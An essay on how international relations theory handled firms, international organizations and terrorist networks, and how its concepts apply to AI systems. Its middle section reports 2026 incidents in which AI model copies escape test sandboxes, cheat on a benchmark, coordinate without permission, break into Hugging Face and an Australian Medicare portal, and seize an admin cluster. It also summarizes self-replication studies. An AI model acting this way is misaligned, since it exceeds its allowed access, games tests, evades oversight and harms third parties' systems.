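# How international relations theory adapted to multinational firms, international organizations and terrorist networks, and what carries over to AI systems

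## States, non-state actors and what a theory must explain

International relations is the branch of political science that studies how states deal with one another and how other actors affect those dealings. Its theories were first developed to explain why states fight, form alliances, trade and sign treaties. From the 1970s onward, scholars had to decide how to treat actors that were not states, first multinational firms and international organizations and then, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, terrorist networks. Some expanded their theories to include these actors, while others argued that the existing theories already covered them. The debate produced concepts about power, bargaining, rules and delegation. AI systems, meaning software that uses an AI model and tools to carry out multi-step tasks, now raise a related question, because a developer (the company or body that builds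 and runs such a system) may operate it in one country while it acts on computers in many others. How much the older concepts help depends on what the scholars who developed them assumed about firms, organizations and armed groups.

### State, sovereignty, anarchy, actor

In this literature, a state is roughly a country. Nye and Welch's textbook chapter *Explaining Conflict and Cooperation* defines a state as an entity that governs an identifiable part of the Earth's surface and is sovereign, meaning that it has the right to govern there and answers to no higher authority. Wales has a good deal of self-government but is not a state in this sense, because it belongs to the United Kingdom.

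To become a state, a territory must have its claim to statehood recognized by other states. They consider whether a government controls the territory, whether anyone else claims it, and how recognition would affect their own interests. Recognition therefore does not always match actual control. Taiwan runs its own affairs but has no seat at the United Nations, and Somalia kept its recognition through years in which no government had effective control of the country.

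Willetts (2001), in *Transnational Actors and International Organizations in Global Politics*, separates three meanings of the word "state": a legal person, a country with its people and its politics, and the apparatus of government. If the state is the whole country, then an oil company or a trade union is part of some state and can hardly count as an actor in its own right. But a firm is separate from the state if "state" means the government, and one can then ask whether the two want the same thing.

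Because every state is sovereign, no authority stands above them all. Scholars call this condition anarchy, but they do not mean disorder. Nye and Welch point out that states settle most of their conflicts peacefully and comply with international law at rates often not far from those for domestic law. Power can also be unevenly spread under anarchy. In 1954 the United States had the power, but not the authority, to remove Guatemala's elected president, Jacobo Árbenz, through a CIA-engineered coup.

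Nye and Welch define an actor as any person or body whose decisions and actions have repercussions for international politics. The definition is broad enough to include both Osama bin Laden and the singer Bono. A non-state actor is any such person or organization that is not a government. Nye and Welch also warn that, strictly speaking, only people, not collectives, decide and act. "Germany attacked Poland" is shorthand that can lead readers to imagine a single mind with a single will. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev made their deal in large part because both had grown frightened of what their own militaries might do without orders. An agent carries out a task that someone else, the principal, has delegated. Soldiers are supposed to be agents, but during the crisis some of them were behaving as actors.

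### The state-centric model

In the state-centric model, states are the only significant actors in world politics and each acts as a single unit. Nye (2025), in *Transnational and Transgovernmental Relations*, a chapter first published in Goodwin and Linklater's *New Dimensions of World Politics* (1975), identified three simplifying assumptions behind the model: the relations that matter are those between states, states act as coherent units, and they put military and political security before their other aims. Nye called this the billiard ball concept of the state, because it predicts what a state will do without looking at what happens inside it. He expected critics to say he was attacking a straw man, and pointed to a popular textbook that drew international politics as little circles with arrows between them.

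Each of the three assumptions can fail on its own. An oil company that sways a government's policy counts against the first, and a general who ignores his president counts against the second. The third looked weak by the time Nye wrote, because money, trade, aid and natural resources had joined security on the agenda of high politics.

Still, there were good reasons for the model. Nye and Welch list four things that set states apart. Most states control fairly well what crosses their borders, they field large armies, they tax and spend far more than any drug cartel, and they alone make and enforce laws. Nye and Keohane (1971) argued against the model in *Transnational Relations and World Politics*, but conceded that states were the most important actors and had a near monopoly on large-scale organized force. Willetts grants that the model also makes the world much easier to think about, by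 reducing it to fewer than 200 units that are all supposedly alike.

Scholars who used the model accepted that other things mattered, but they placed geography, technology and domestic politics in the "environment" of the state system, as forces that act on states from outside. They treated even nuclear weapons, which changed world politics drastically, as an input to it. They put cross-border business and private organizations in the same category. Treating these two this way is a fair simplification where their effects are small or reach world politics only through governments.

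Focusing on states stops being fair when it becomes part of the field's definition. Willetts argues that if international relations simply means relations between states, then all other actors are secondary by definition and no evidence could count against that. He quotes a state-centric writer, Alan James, who would consider non-state actors only "just as and when they influence what goes on between states". Willetts replies that one might as well consider governments only when they influence what goes on among non-governmental organizations. His reply leaves open whether states matter less than James thought, but it shows that the ranking has to be based on evidence, issue by issue.

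Scholars had seen the difficulty well before the 1970s. Arnold Wolfers wrote in 1959, in a passage that Nye and Keohane quote, that "the Vatican, the Arabian-American Oil Company, and a host of other nonstate entities" could on occasion affect the course of international events. When they did, he wrote, they became actors and competitors of the nation-state. The Vatican is the seat of a world church and has almost no territory, while the Arabian-American Oil Company was a company through which American oil firms worked the Saudi concession. Wolfers attributed the influence of both to people identifying themselves and their interests with bodies other than the nation-state. That explanation depends on human loyalty, so an actor with no members would need a different one. His remark had little effect for a decade. Nye and Keohane found that the literature on NATO, the Western military alliance,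 still concentrated on state policies alone.

### Three schools

Realists start from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states to enforce promises. They argue that states must therefore look after their own security, and that the distribution of power among the strongest states explains most of what happens in international politics. Some strands of realism leave more room for non-state actors than others. *Realism and Non-State Actors Revisited* (Laksmana 2013) adopts a count of six strands.

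Liberal institutionalists accept anarchy and that states follow their own interests, but they expect more cooperation than realists do. Shared rules and organizations help governments see who has kept a promise, so even states with little trust in each other can gain from an agreement.

Transnationalists study transnational relations, which Nye and Keohane defined in 1971 as contacts, coalitions and interactions across borders that governments' central foreign policy organs do not control. They hold that anyone who knows only governments' policies and capabilities will often mispredict outcomes.

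None of the three has displaced the others. *Transnational Actors and World Politics* (Risse 2002) reviewed the literature and found little systematic evidence that a "society world" of firms and private organizations had overtaken the "state world". Risse thought it more useful to study how the two affect each other than to ask which was winning. Two decades later, Baker (2023) still described a debate between those who see states as the dominant force and those who stress the rise of transnational actors.

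### Firms, organizations and networks

Willetts abandoned the label "non-state actor" because it covers such different bodies. He also complained that the label left unclear whether it included organizations made up of states. For comparing theories, the most important facts about each kind of body are who creates it, what it controls, and how a state can gain power over it.

Private investors create multinational firms, usually as national companies that later expand abroad. These firms control capital, plant, technology and jobs. Willetts counted about 60,000 major transnational companies at the turn of the century, with more than 500,000 foreign affiliates, and reported that each of the 50 largest industrial ones had annual sales above the gross national product of 132 UN members. Such comparisons somewhat overstate the firms' relative size, because sales include the cost of what a company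 buys from others, while national product counts only value added.

A state can reach a firm through its property, its staff and its legal home. To slow France's nuclear programme in the mid-1960s, the United States forbade IBM-France to sell certain computers to the French government. The order worked on a company operating in France because its parent was American. Firms' ties to their home country were strong at the time. Nye and Keohane cite a survey of 150 US multinationals in which 21 percent of employees, but only 1.5 percent of managers, were non-American. Firms can still get around a single government's rules by moving production to a country with laxer ones, or by sending goods to an embargoed country through a third.

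International organizations, meaning intergovernmental ones such as the United Nations, are created by agreement among states, which are their only members. Willetts put the number of such organizations at about 250. Each controls a staff, a budget, procedures and often information that no single member has, but it has no territory or population of its own to tax. Member states can influence it by voting, paying or withholding money, placing their nationals in the secretariat, or leaving. Less developed states at the United Nations have pressed for "equitable geographical distribution" of secretariat posts partly to gain this influence. A member that can easily block an organization's action may still find it hard to direct the organization, because the other members have the same means of influence.

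Private individuals also create terrorist networks. No state licenses such a network, though a state may shelter or fund it. Its resources are fighters, money, hiding places and the appeal of its cause, and it can usually do far less violence than a functioning state. A government that wants to stop it has no registered office to serve with an order, no seat in an assembly to withdraw and few fixed assets to seize. It can hunt the members, cut off the money or put pressure on any state that gives them refuge. Realism has had the least to offer here. Laksmana, who defends realism, concedes that the school as a whole contributes little to explaining terrorist groups or how to respond to them. He makes an exception for neoclassical realism, which looks inside the state at how governments arrive at their foreign policies.

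### Three ways to adapt a theory

Some scholars responded to such bodies by adding them to the theory as actors. Nye and Keohane took the standard diagram, in which societies deal with each other only through their governments, and added lines for the dealings that bypassed governments. The new diagram describes the world more accurately, but once it includes banks, churches, trade unions and revolutionary movements, it is hard to say who should be left out.

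Others kept states as the structure of the theory and explained non-state actors within it. Kenneth Waltz, the leading structural realist, defended this approach by arguing that the major states set the terms on which everyone else operates. Laksmana's neoclassical realists take a milder approach and treat firms and private organizations as pressure groups that push a government towards one foreign policy or another. This keeps the theory simple, but it also fixes the role of non-state actors in advance, and a firm or an armed group that acts against the wishes of every government concerned will fit that role badly.

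A third approach was to change what the theory had to explain. A theory of how a copper mine's profits are divided must include the mining company, even though a theory of why great powers go to war can mostly leave out firms like IBM. Research on bargaining between firms and host governments took this approach, as did research on why states follow common rules in a single area such as trade and why they delegate tasks to organizations. Charles Glaser, a realist whom Laksmana quotes, defended realism on the same grounds, arguing that it exists to explain relations between states and so no one should be surprised that it explains less about other actors. On this view, much of the dispute between the schools was about which question to ask. But the two sides also disagreed about how to explain the same events, since Nye and Keohane claimed that transnational relations affect dealings between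 governments too.

### What a concept presupposes about an actor

The concepts that came out of this work tend to assume that the actor has certain features. Scholars seldom had to spell these out because the firms, organizations and armed groups they studied mostly had them. Five recur: a lasting identity, interests of its own, something to lose, a place or state through which others can reach it, and a boundary that separates it from other actors. The questions for each concept are whether it needs a given feature and what remains of the concept if that feature is missing. An AI system that lacks most of the five might still fall under a concept that does not need them, or the concept might apply to the system's developer instead.

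An actor's identity over time matters whenever its conduct now depends on later reward or punishment. A host government can make a bargain with a mining company because the same company will still be there in ten years, even if different people are running it. States also last through changes of government.

It is hard to establish that an organization has interests separate from its government's. Nye and Keohane wrote of organizations with "private foreign policies", but some of their examples were British and American trade unions whose policies abroad resembled those of their own governments. When the policies match, a scholar loses little by treating the organization as an instrument of the state. The claim that it is an actor in its own right becomes testable when the policies differ.

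An actor with nothing to lose has no reason to fear a threat. Firms can lose assets and markets, organizations can lose funds and members, and militants can lose their liberty or their lives, though some accept that loss beforehand. Someone must also be able to take these things away, and in practice that has nearly always meant finding the state on whose territory the actor lives, banks or keeps its property. The American order to IBM-France, for example, depended on its parent company being subject to American law.

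Scholars have least examined the assumption that an actor has a clear boundary. When a firm ships goods from its factory in one country to its own subsidiary in another, customs officers treat the shipment as foreign trade, while the firm's accountants treat it as an internal transfer. Willetts cites an estimate that such transfers made up about a third of world trade in goods. Whether the shipment involves one actor or two depends on where the observer draws the boundary. For an AI system, the boundary could include a single running copy, every copy of the same model, or the software and its developer together, and each choice would change who or what a threat, bargain or rule is addressed to.

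## What AI systems have done across borders, and who answered for it

In 2026, AI systems that American developers were testing broke into computers belonging to other companies and the Australian government, though nobody had meant them to. These incidents are good test cases for the older concepts because a fair amount is known about what the systems did and whom governments blamed. The two best-documented cases involve OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Less is public about similar breaches by systems from Anthropic and Google.

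### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is an American company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. For these tests, it had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products use. It ran each copy of a model in an isolated virtual computer that should have kept it off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, copies escaped on 8 July and compromised Hugging Face's systems on 11–13 July. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of these copies were of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the others were of GPT-5.6 Sol.

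The copies were looking for answers to the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93 percent of the tasks the copies discussed with one another were among those 198. Many copies already had the right answer by cheating, but they carried on because they wrongly inferred that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. The attack on Hugging Face therefore earned them no extra marks.

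OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from AI, investigate on its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 copies communicated without permission. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the copies took part in the attack, according to a summary in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The investigators worked unpaid for six days. OpenAI decided what access they had, which limited their independence, and one reader complained about this in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning*.

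Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself but could not tell who was behind it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that on 16 July the company announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it and that it had gone to law enforcement. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face the next day and went public on 21 July. For five days, the authorities had a complaint against an attacker that nobody had publicly identified. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, but he did not address whether the software could have intentions of its own.

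Both companies are American, so this case crossed a corporate boundary more clearly than a national one.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian case did cross a national border. During an internal test, OpenAI had asked one of its systems to research public spending on medicine. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the system tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. This account comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. The system retrieved public files and non-public ones, including aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the system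 had reached patient records.

Almost three months passed before anyone in Australia knew about the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia's address for public tip-offs. Staff there saw the email the next day, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September. At a parliamentary hearing the following month, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

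Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raised the matter with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes him as calling how the notification was made "unacceptable". His government set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether anyone had committed a crime.

A parliamentary committee on AI held the hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Altman declined to appear and sent Kwon, who opened with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon said the company had waited to speak to those affected because it wanted more facts first. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its systems had accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites, and it had told more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents involving its systems.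 It had also become quicker to give warning. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that when a system got into a New South Wales government site shortly before the hearing, OpenAI warned the state within 48 hours.

On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the incident and accepted them all, but did not release the review. It announced an AI safety regulator that could penalize companies, and said it planned to legislate in 2027. One recommendation was to consider making developers report misbehaviour by their systems within a fixed time. Reporting had until then been voluntary, as OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament. Both said they would welcome a legal duty to report, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

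It remains unclear whether OpenAI broke Australian law. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the system broke no current law, but it also reports that the Australian Federal Police did not open an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. That procedural reason does not show whether existing offences cover a break-in that no person ordered. The Associated Press report in Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* leaves the legal question open, which seems safer.

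### Anthropic, Google and the cases nobody has heard of

Anthropic's systems have also breached other organizations' computers. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports that the company traced the breaches to tests it had set up wrongly, the earliest of them in April. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said in Sydney that a search of hundreds of millions of transcripts had found no breach of an Australian government site.

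Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during a security test in May, according to the Ukrainian news item *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (bzh.life). The item calls this the first known case of its kind, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's dates. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, though some of these may not have reached anyone else's computers.

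Most of what is public about these breaches comes from the developers, who own the logs, decide how far back to search and, in most countries, choose whom to tell. Hugging Face is the main exception, because it detected the attack before OpenAI did. The known cases are therefore probably a poor guide to how often breaches happen, though a better one to how governments react.

### Whom governments held to account

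The Australian government dealt with the developer throughout. Albanese described the system much like a trespasser, saying it had met clear barriers and would not take no for an answer, but he complained to Altman. The committee questioned Kwon, and the planned penalties will apply to companies.

The proposed changes to criminal law would also place responsibility on companies or their executives rather than on the software. The review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) describes as applying to a company whose AI model does harm and which "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at the company wanted the harm or knew about it. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, defended the idea by saying that nobody should be able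 to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded", as quoted in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). He was comparing the computer to a gun, and gun laws apply to the gun's owner. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, wanted to go further and make the people who run AI companies criminally liable, because he considered the companies too rich for fines to hurt.

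There are a few partial exceptions. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This measure targeted the system itself, but OpenAI took it as the owner, much as an airline grounds a faulty aircraft. The copies also dealt with one another during the attack, posting requests for help, orders to wait and, in one case, a six-minute deadline. One copy refused to join in and produced text calling another copy's activity malicious. A commenter on the investigators' report asked for that copy's name so that people could honour it. This is the clearest instance of someone treating an AI system as deserving credit for its conduct, but the commenter was a private reader with no power to act on it.

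### What sets these systems apart

Earlier non-state actors grew by recruiting. Firms had to hire staff, and armed groups had to find and train fighters. A developer can start another copy of a model whenever it has a free computer, which makes it difficult to say what counts as one actor. The group of copies that attacked Hugging Face did not correspond to a single model or to the company that developed them. It included copies of two models, about 500 of the copies that were exchanging messages were not part of it, and it acted against the developer's wishes. It was not well organized either, since some copies ignored others' requests to pause.

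The group's continuity was also odd. On 5 July OpenAI took down the internal service through which copies had been leaving messages, and it wiped the messages when it later rebuilt the service. By 8 July copies were using the service to exchange messages again. The model itself had probably learned some of the habit, because OpenAI had trained it during weeks when such messages were available. A government that wanted to punish the group or bargain with it would have struggled to find anything besides the model and the company that lasted from one week to the next.

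The speed of AI systems also matters, mostly because governments are slower. Greenblatt reports that within four hours the copies had found a way to cheat on any task in the test. Hugging Face counted tens of thousands of automated actions in a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In Australia, news of a breach took nine days to get from an agency's inbox to the prime minister's office. Threats and bargains need time for each side to respond to the other, and when AI systems act this fast, a government can realistically deal only with the developer.

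Governments can deal with the developer because every copy runs on hardware that somebody owns. OpenAI halted the test on 19 July, whereas nobody can switch off an armed group. But an owner has to notice the problem and decide to act. On 27 June OpenAI's staff had traced suspicious activity to the same test, and those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. An owner's control over its hardware can also weaken. Between 13 and 19 July the copies gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

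Self-replication would weaken it much further. A system self-replicates when it copies its own weights to another computer and starts running there without help. The copies that attacked Hugging Face only sent commands to its servers, while the models themselves ran at OpenAI. So far the evidence for self-replication comes from tests. *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* (Pan and colleagues, 2024) reported that two openly available models made working copies of themselves in 50 and 90 percent of trials. Those models had access to their own files, so the experiment is little evidence of whether a model could get its weights out of a guarded data centre. *RepliBench* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested the steps of self-replication separately. It found that the best models of the time could rent computers and copy weights out of weakly protected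 systems, but had difficulty passing cloud providers' identity checks and setting up copies that would last. Both tests predate the systems in the Hugging Face case by more than a year, so they may understate what current systems can do.

Until an AI system can keep itself running elsewhere, it has an owner who can be located. Shareholders own a multinational firm but not its staff, and a terrorist network has no owner.

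### Tools or actors

In *AI and the future of IR*, Erskine (2024) argued that AI systems are tools of the people and states that use them. Her subject is moral agency, the capacity to bear duties and deserve blame, whether or not one is acting for a principal. A moral agent must be able to deliberate, understand its actions and their likely results, evaluate its own reasons, and act on that evaluation. She thinks states and other formal organizations can meet these conditions, but machines don't because they lack what she calls reflexive autonomy.

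She also worries that if people come to see machines as responsible for what happens in a war, they will expect less of the soldiers and governments who use them. She doubts that international relations is well placed to resolve this, because its theorists have long assumed, without explaining why, that states are agents, and many of them dismissed intergovernmental organizations with capacities similar to those of states as mere instruments.

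*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) makes the opposing proposal, that some advanced AI systems should count as a fourth kind of actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises. The paper argues that AI systems already distribute resources and limit people's choices, because they screen job applicants, decide on loans and carry out financial trades with little human involvement. It adds that lawmakers regulate AI by analogy with products, infrastructure or online platforms, and that each analogy brings rules that clash with the others. The paper insists that its claim is about function and implies nothing about consciousness or personhood. It also limits its proposals to liberal democracies with market economies, which leaves open how well the idea would apply to world politics.

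The two positions could both be right, since a system could have great influence and still be unable to bear a duty. Nye and Welch's broad definition of an actor, which requires only international repercussions, is closer to *The Digital Gorilla* than to Erskine. The Medicare system arguably meets it. The breach led Australia to plan a new regulator, and it was one reason for the revised foreign policy that Foreign Minister Penny Wong presented in November, according to UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026).

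Still, most of the examples in *The Digital Gorilla* are weak evidence that AI systems are separate actors. A system that rejects loan applications by a bank's criteria is exercising the bank's power, much as trade unions that followed their governments' line abroad exercised their governments' power. The 2026 break-ins are better evidence, because OpenAI plainly did not want its systems to attack Hugging Face. But the systems were trying to score well on a test that OpenAI had set. They used means that OpenAI did not want, which they could have done without having interests of their own.

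The same incidents don't fit Erskine's word "tool" well. A tool serves its user's purposes, but OpenAI itself says the attack consisted of "dangerous actions that no human directed". One copy produced text calling its next action "arguably unauthorized", then took that action. That resembles the evaluation of reasons that Erskine requires, though it is hard to know how reliable such text is as evidence. The investigators found that 7 percent of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. Erskine did say that her judgement would need revisiting as the technology developed.

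Australia has so far agreed with her about who should answer for the harm. Its proposed offence would make the company the defendant, but the wording gives some support to the other view because it refers to an AI model that "engages in harmful conduct".

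## Transnational relations: adding actors to the picture

A scholar can apply the concept of transnational relations to the Medicare breach without first deciding whether an AI system is a tool or an actor. The concept classifies events by whether each party belongs to a government, an intergovernmental organization or neither. Nye and Keohane set it out in 1971 in a special issue of *International Organization*. Their contributors wrote about multinational firms, airlines, trade unions, revolutionary movements, the Catholic Church and the Ford Foundation, so the editors needed a definition simple enough to cover them all.

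### Which dealings are transnational

Nye and Keohane started by dividing what moves across borders into four kinds of flow. Communication is the movement of information, including beliefs and doctrines. Transportation is the movement of physical objects, from merchandise to weapons. Finance is the movement of money and credit, and travel is the movement of people. Many activities combine several flows, and trade and war need all four.

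A cross-border interaction is transnational if at least one party is not an agent of a government or an intergovernmental organization, even if governments also take part. It is interstate if governments start and sustain it almost entirely by themselves, as they do with most wars. The category depends on the parties, whatever moves between them. When one defence ministry sells rifles to another, the sale is interstate, but when a private dealer sells the same rifles to a foreign defence ministry, it is transnational.

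The rule leaves out much of what private groups do in politics. A group can join a coalition that influences its own government, or deal directly with foreign governments and societies. Nye and Keohane took this distinction from the political scientist J. David Singer and counted only the direct dealings as transnational. An American steel company that lobbies Washington for a tariff is taking part in domestic politics, even if the tariff hurts Japanese steelmakers. Lobbying in Tokyo would count as transnational because the company would be bypassing its own government.

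Transnational interactions do not require anyone to travel. Bankers can move large sums abroad from their offices, and a trade union with no foreign branches can still take part. For organizations that operate regularly in several countries, Nye and Keohane also counted everything they do outside their home state, even when nothing crosses a border at the time. By this definition, a deal between the Standard Oil Company of New Jersey and the French government is transnational even if the two sides negotiated it entirely in Paris, but IBM's sale of a computer in Des Moines, Iowa, is not, because it takes place in IBM's home state, the United States.

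Applying the definition therefore requires knowing where an organization's home is. In 1971 this was usually clear, because most such organizations still had strong national ties. Nye and Keohane called an organization "geocentric" only if its leadership and behaviour no longer showed any special tie to one or two states. They thought organizations became geocentric slowly, often only under pressure from host governments.

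### When a dealing becomes political

Most transnational interactions, such as a tourist buying a postcard in Rome, have nothing to do with politics. Nye and Keohane defined politics as relationships in which at least one actor consciously uses resources, including threats and punishment, to get other actors to behave differently than they otherwise would. On this definition, world politics is all political interaction between significant actors.

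To be significant, a person or organization has to be somewhat autonomous, control substantial resources and take part in political relationships with other actors across state lines. Nye and Keohane adapted these definitions from the political scientist Oran Young. They gave economic boycotts, airline hijackings and religious excommunication as examples of techniques that make a transnational organization political, because each is a way to change someone else's behavior.

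"Somewhat" and "substantial" have no thresholds, so two scholars could apply the definition honestly and disagree. Nye and Keohane knew that a broad definition of politics tends to have no clear limits. They accepted the risk because defining politics as whatever states do would have ruled out studying firms and unions.

Their definition is stricter than Nye and Welch's test of international repercussions. A physicist whose discovery upsets the military balance passes that test, but she is not a significant actor in the 1971 sense unless she uses what she controls to put pressure on someone. The definition depends heavily on the word "consciously," which nobody needed to examine for firms and churches because people ran them.

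### Five effects on dealings between governments

The special issue's general claim was that transnational relations make societies more sensitive to one another, which changes how their governments deal with each other. Nye and Keohane cited the economist Richard Cooper's argument that once firms and banks make decisions across borders, a small change in one state's policy can have large effects on the whole system. They also pointed to student radicals in different countries, who had suddenly adopted similar demands and tactics without direct contact, because they could watch one another on television.

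Nye and Keohane then listed five more specific effects, starting with changes in attitudes. People may come to see another country differently after meeting its citizens, reading what they write or buying its cars. Organizations also spread attitudes on purpose, as Protestant missionaries did in the nineteenth century. Nye and Keohane did not expect these changes always to create goodwill.

Another effect they described is international pluralism, in which interest groups in different countries link up, usually through an organization that coordinates them. That organization may then encourage new national branches, and the links may affect how each group tries to influence its own government.

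Transnational relations also constrain governments by making them dependent on things they do not control, so that a policy they might otherwise choose would have consequences they are unwilling to accept. A country in the world monetary system may be unable to run its own monetary policy without drastic changes to its economy. Even a totalitarian government that wants to keep up in science may have to let its scientists read foreign journals. Some of the difficulties are bureaucratic. Ministries tend to follow standard procedures, and Nye and Keohane thought that a new kind of actor might behave in ways those procedures were not designed to handle.

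Transnational relations give some governments new means of influencing others. The American order to IBM-France is the best-known example, and the United States also used American firms' foreign operations to extend its embargoes against China and Cuba. Roughly equal states can both use such means, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they explored arms control through the Pugwash conferences, which brought scientists together to discuss world affairs. When states are unequal, the advantage may go to the one at the centre of the network, which was already stronger.

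Finally, autonomous organizations may follow private foreign policies that clash with those of governments. The economist Lawrence Krause wrote in the special issue that about twenty banks had enough money to defeat monetary authorities in the short run, even in very powerful countries. Nye and Keohane thought that international oil companies had almost certainly worsened Britain's conflict with Iran in 1951–1953 and America's with Cuba in 1959–1961. The same companies tried to improve American relations with the Arab world, but Zionism, another transnational force, partly frustrated their efforts.

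Only one of the five effects, private foreign policies, requires an autonomous actor. Nye and Keohane held that the other four could follow from transnational interactions alone, though organizations might produce them too. This is convincing for attitudes, dependence and government influence. It is less convincing for pluralism, which they defined as the linking of groups in structures that usually include a transnational organization. But even an organization that only passes on messages and arranges meetings would be enough to link the groups.

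Most of the evidence came from essays on single organizations or issues, such as the Ford Foundation or private finance, where transnational activity was plentiful. Studies chosen this way can show that an effect occurs and how, but not how often it occurs or how often governments settled matters among themselves without interference. Nye and Keohane themselves noted that transnational influence is also hard to measure. A state may "win" every open confrontation with a transnational organization and yet have changed its policy beforehand to avoid worse ones, and that kind of influence leaves little trace.

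### Wanting control and having it

One question behind the special issue was whether governments had suffered a "loss of control". Nye and Keohane came to think the phrase was misleading. Governments had rarely controlled their environment for long when technology or large social forces were changing it quickly, and small and middle powers had always had to adapt. American policymakers perhaps had less control in 1971 than in the 1950s, but the 1950s had been unusual.

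Governments were clearly trying to do more than they once had. Before 1914, few tried to plan economic growth or promote full employment, so flows of money across borders mattered less to them. A government that promises full employment has to care about those flows because they can undo its plans. Nye and Keohane used the term "control gap" for the difference between the control a government wants and the control it can achieve.

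The gap can widen while a government's abilities stay the same or even improve, if its ambitions grow faster. Showing that transnational relations have weakened a state therefore requires looking at both its abilities and its ambitions. The gap also need not widen for every state, because transnational relations may shift control from states at the edge of a network to those at its centre.

### Position and role

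At a Harvard conference in June 1970, before the special issue appeared, someone objected that the definition considered only an actor's position, meaning whether the actor was inside or outside a government. Officials do not always act on behalf of their governments. American military officers sometimes worked with officers of allied countries against other parts of the American government. The agriculture ministers of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, all fought annual budget battles against their finance ministers, and colleagues thought they had come to resemble "an exclusive club". A deal between two such ministers is interstate politics if we classify them by position, but closer to an alliance of farm lobbies if we classify them by role, meaning the part each is actually playing.

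Nye and Keohane conceded the point but still classified actors by position, for practical reasons. Anyone can see whether a person works for a government, and every actor can be classified as governmental, intergovernmental or nongovernmental. A person's role can shift between these categories. They thought it would be arbitrary, even with perfect knowledge, to say when an official stops acting for the government and starts acting on his own.

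Nye and Keohane brought the concept of role back in the conclusion to the special issue, where they added a second dimension to their classification, the degree of control the centre has over the parts. They credited this addition largely to Edward Miles, one of their contributors. An actor could now be a whole government or a part of one acting independently, and the same applied to private organizations. They cited an oil company that had no position on oil imports into the United States, a question that seemed vital to it, because its divisions could not agree. The state-centric model had treated governments as units, and it would have been odd to correct that but treat firms as units.

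The next step was to study these parts of governments directly. *Transgovernmental Relations and International Organizations* (Keohane and Nye 1974) defined transgovernmental relations as direct interactions between sub-units of different governments that cabinets or chief executives do not control or closely guide. In 1971, "transnational relations" had been a broad term that included dealings between parts of governments. The article dropped that usage as confusing and kept "transnational" for interactions with a nongovernmental party.

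This replaces a question about what an official intends with one about how closely his superiors guide him. The new question is still hard to answer, because leaders often prefer not to know, but a researcher can look for instructions, reports and reprimands. Keohane also argued that such dealings happen both because departments of the same government have conflicting interests and because officials in different countries know each other personally. International organizations make such dealings easier by shaping how officials define an issue and by bringing together departments that want the same thing.

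Staff of the Food and Agriculture Organization, a UN agency, conspired with African governments to block their own director's decision to move two offices. A 1969 UN report found that one minister after another had argued in a specialized agency for policies that directly contradicted his own government's policy towards the UN system as a whole. Disunity could also put a powerful state at a disadvantage. In negotiations over American bases in Spain, the US government was divided, while the Spanish government apparently was not. Keohane lists Spain, Israel, Canada and Nationalist China among the countries that exploited such divisions to make up for their lack of power.

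### Complex interdependence

In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), Keohane and Nye turned from who the actors were to when they mattered most. They described a relationship they called complex interdependence, which has three features. Several channels connect the societies, including formal diplomacy, transgovernmental contacts and transnational ties. The issues between them have no fixed order of importance, so military security does not automatically come first. Their governments do not use military force against each other, at least on the issues in question.

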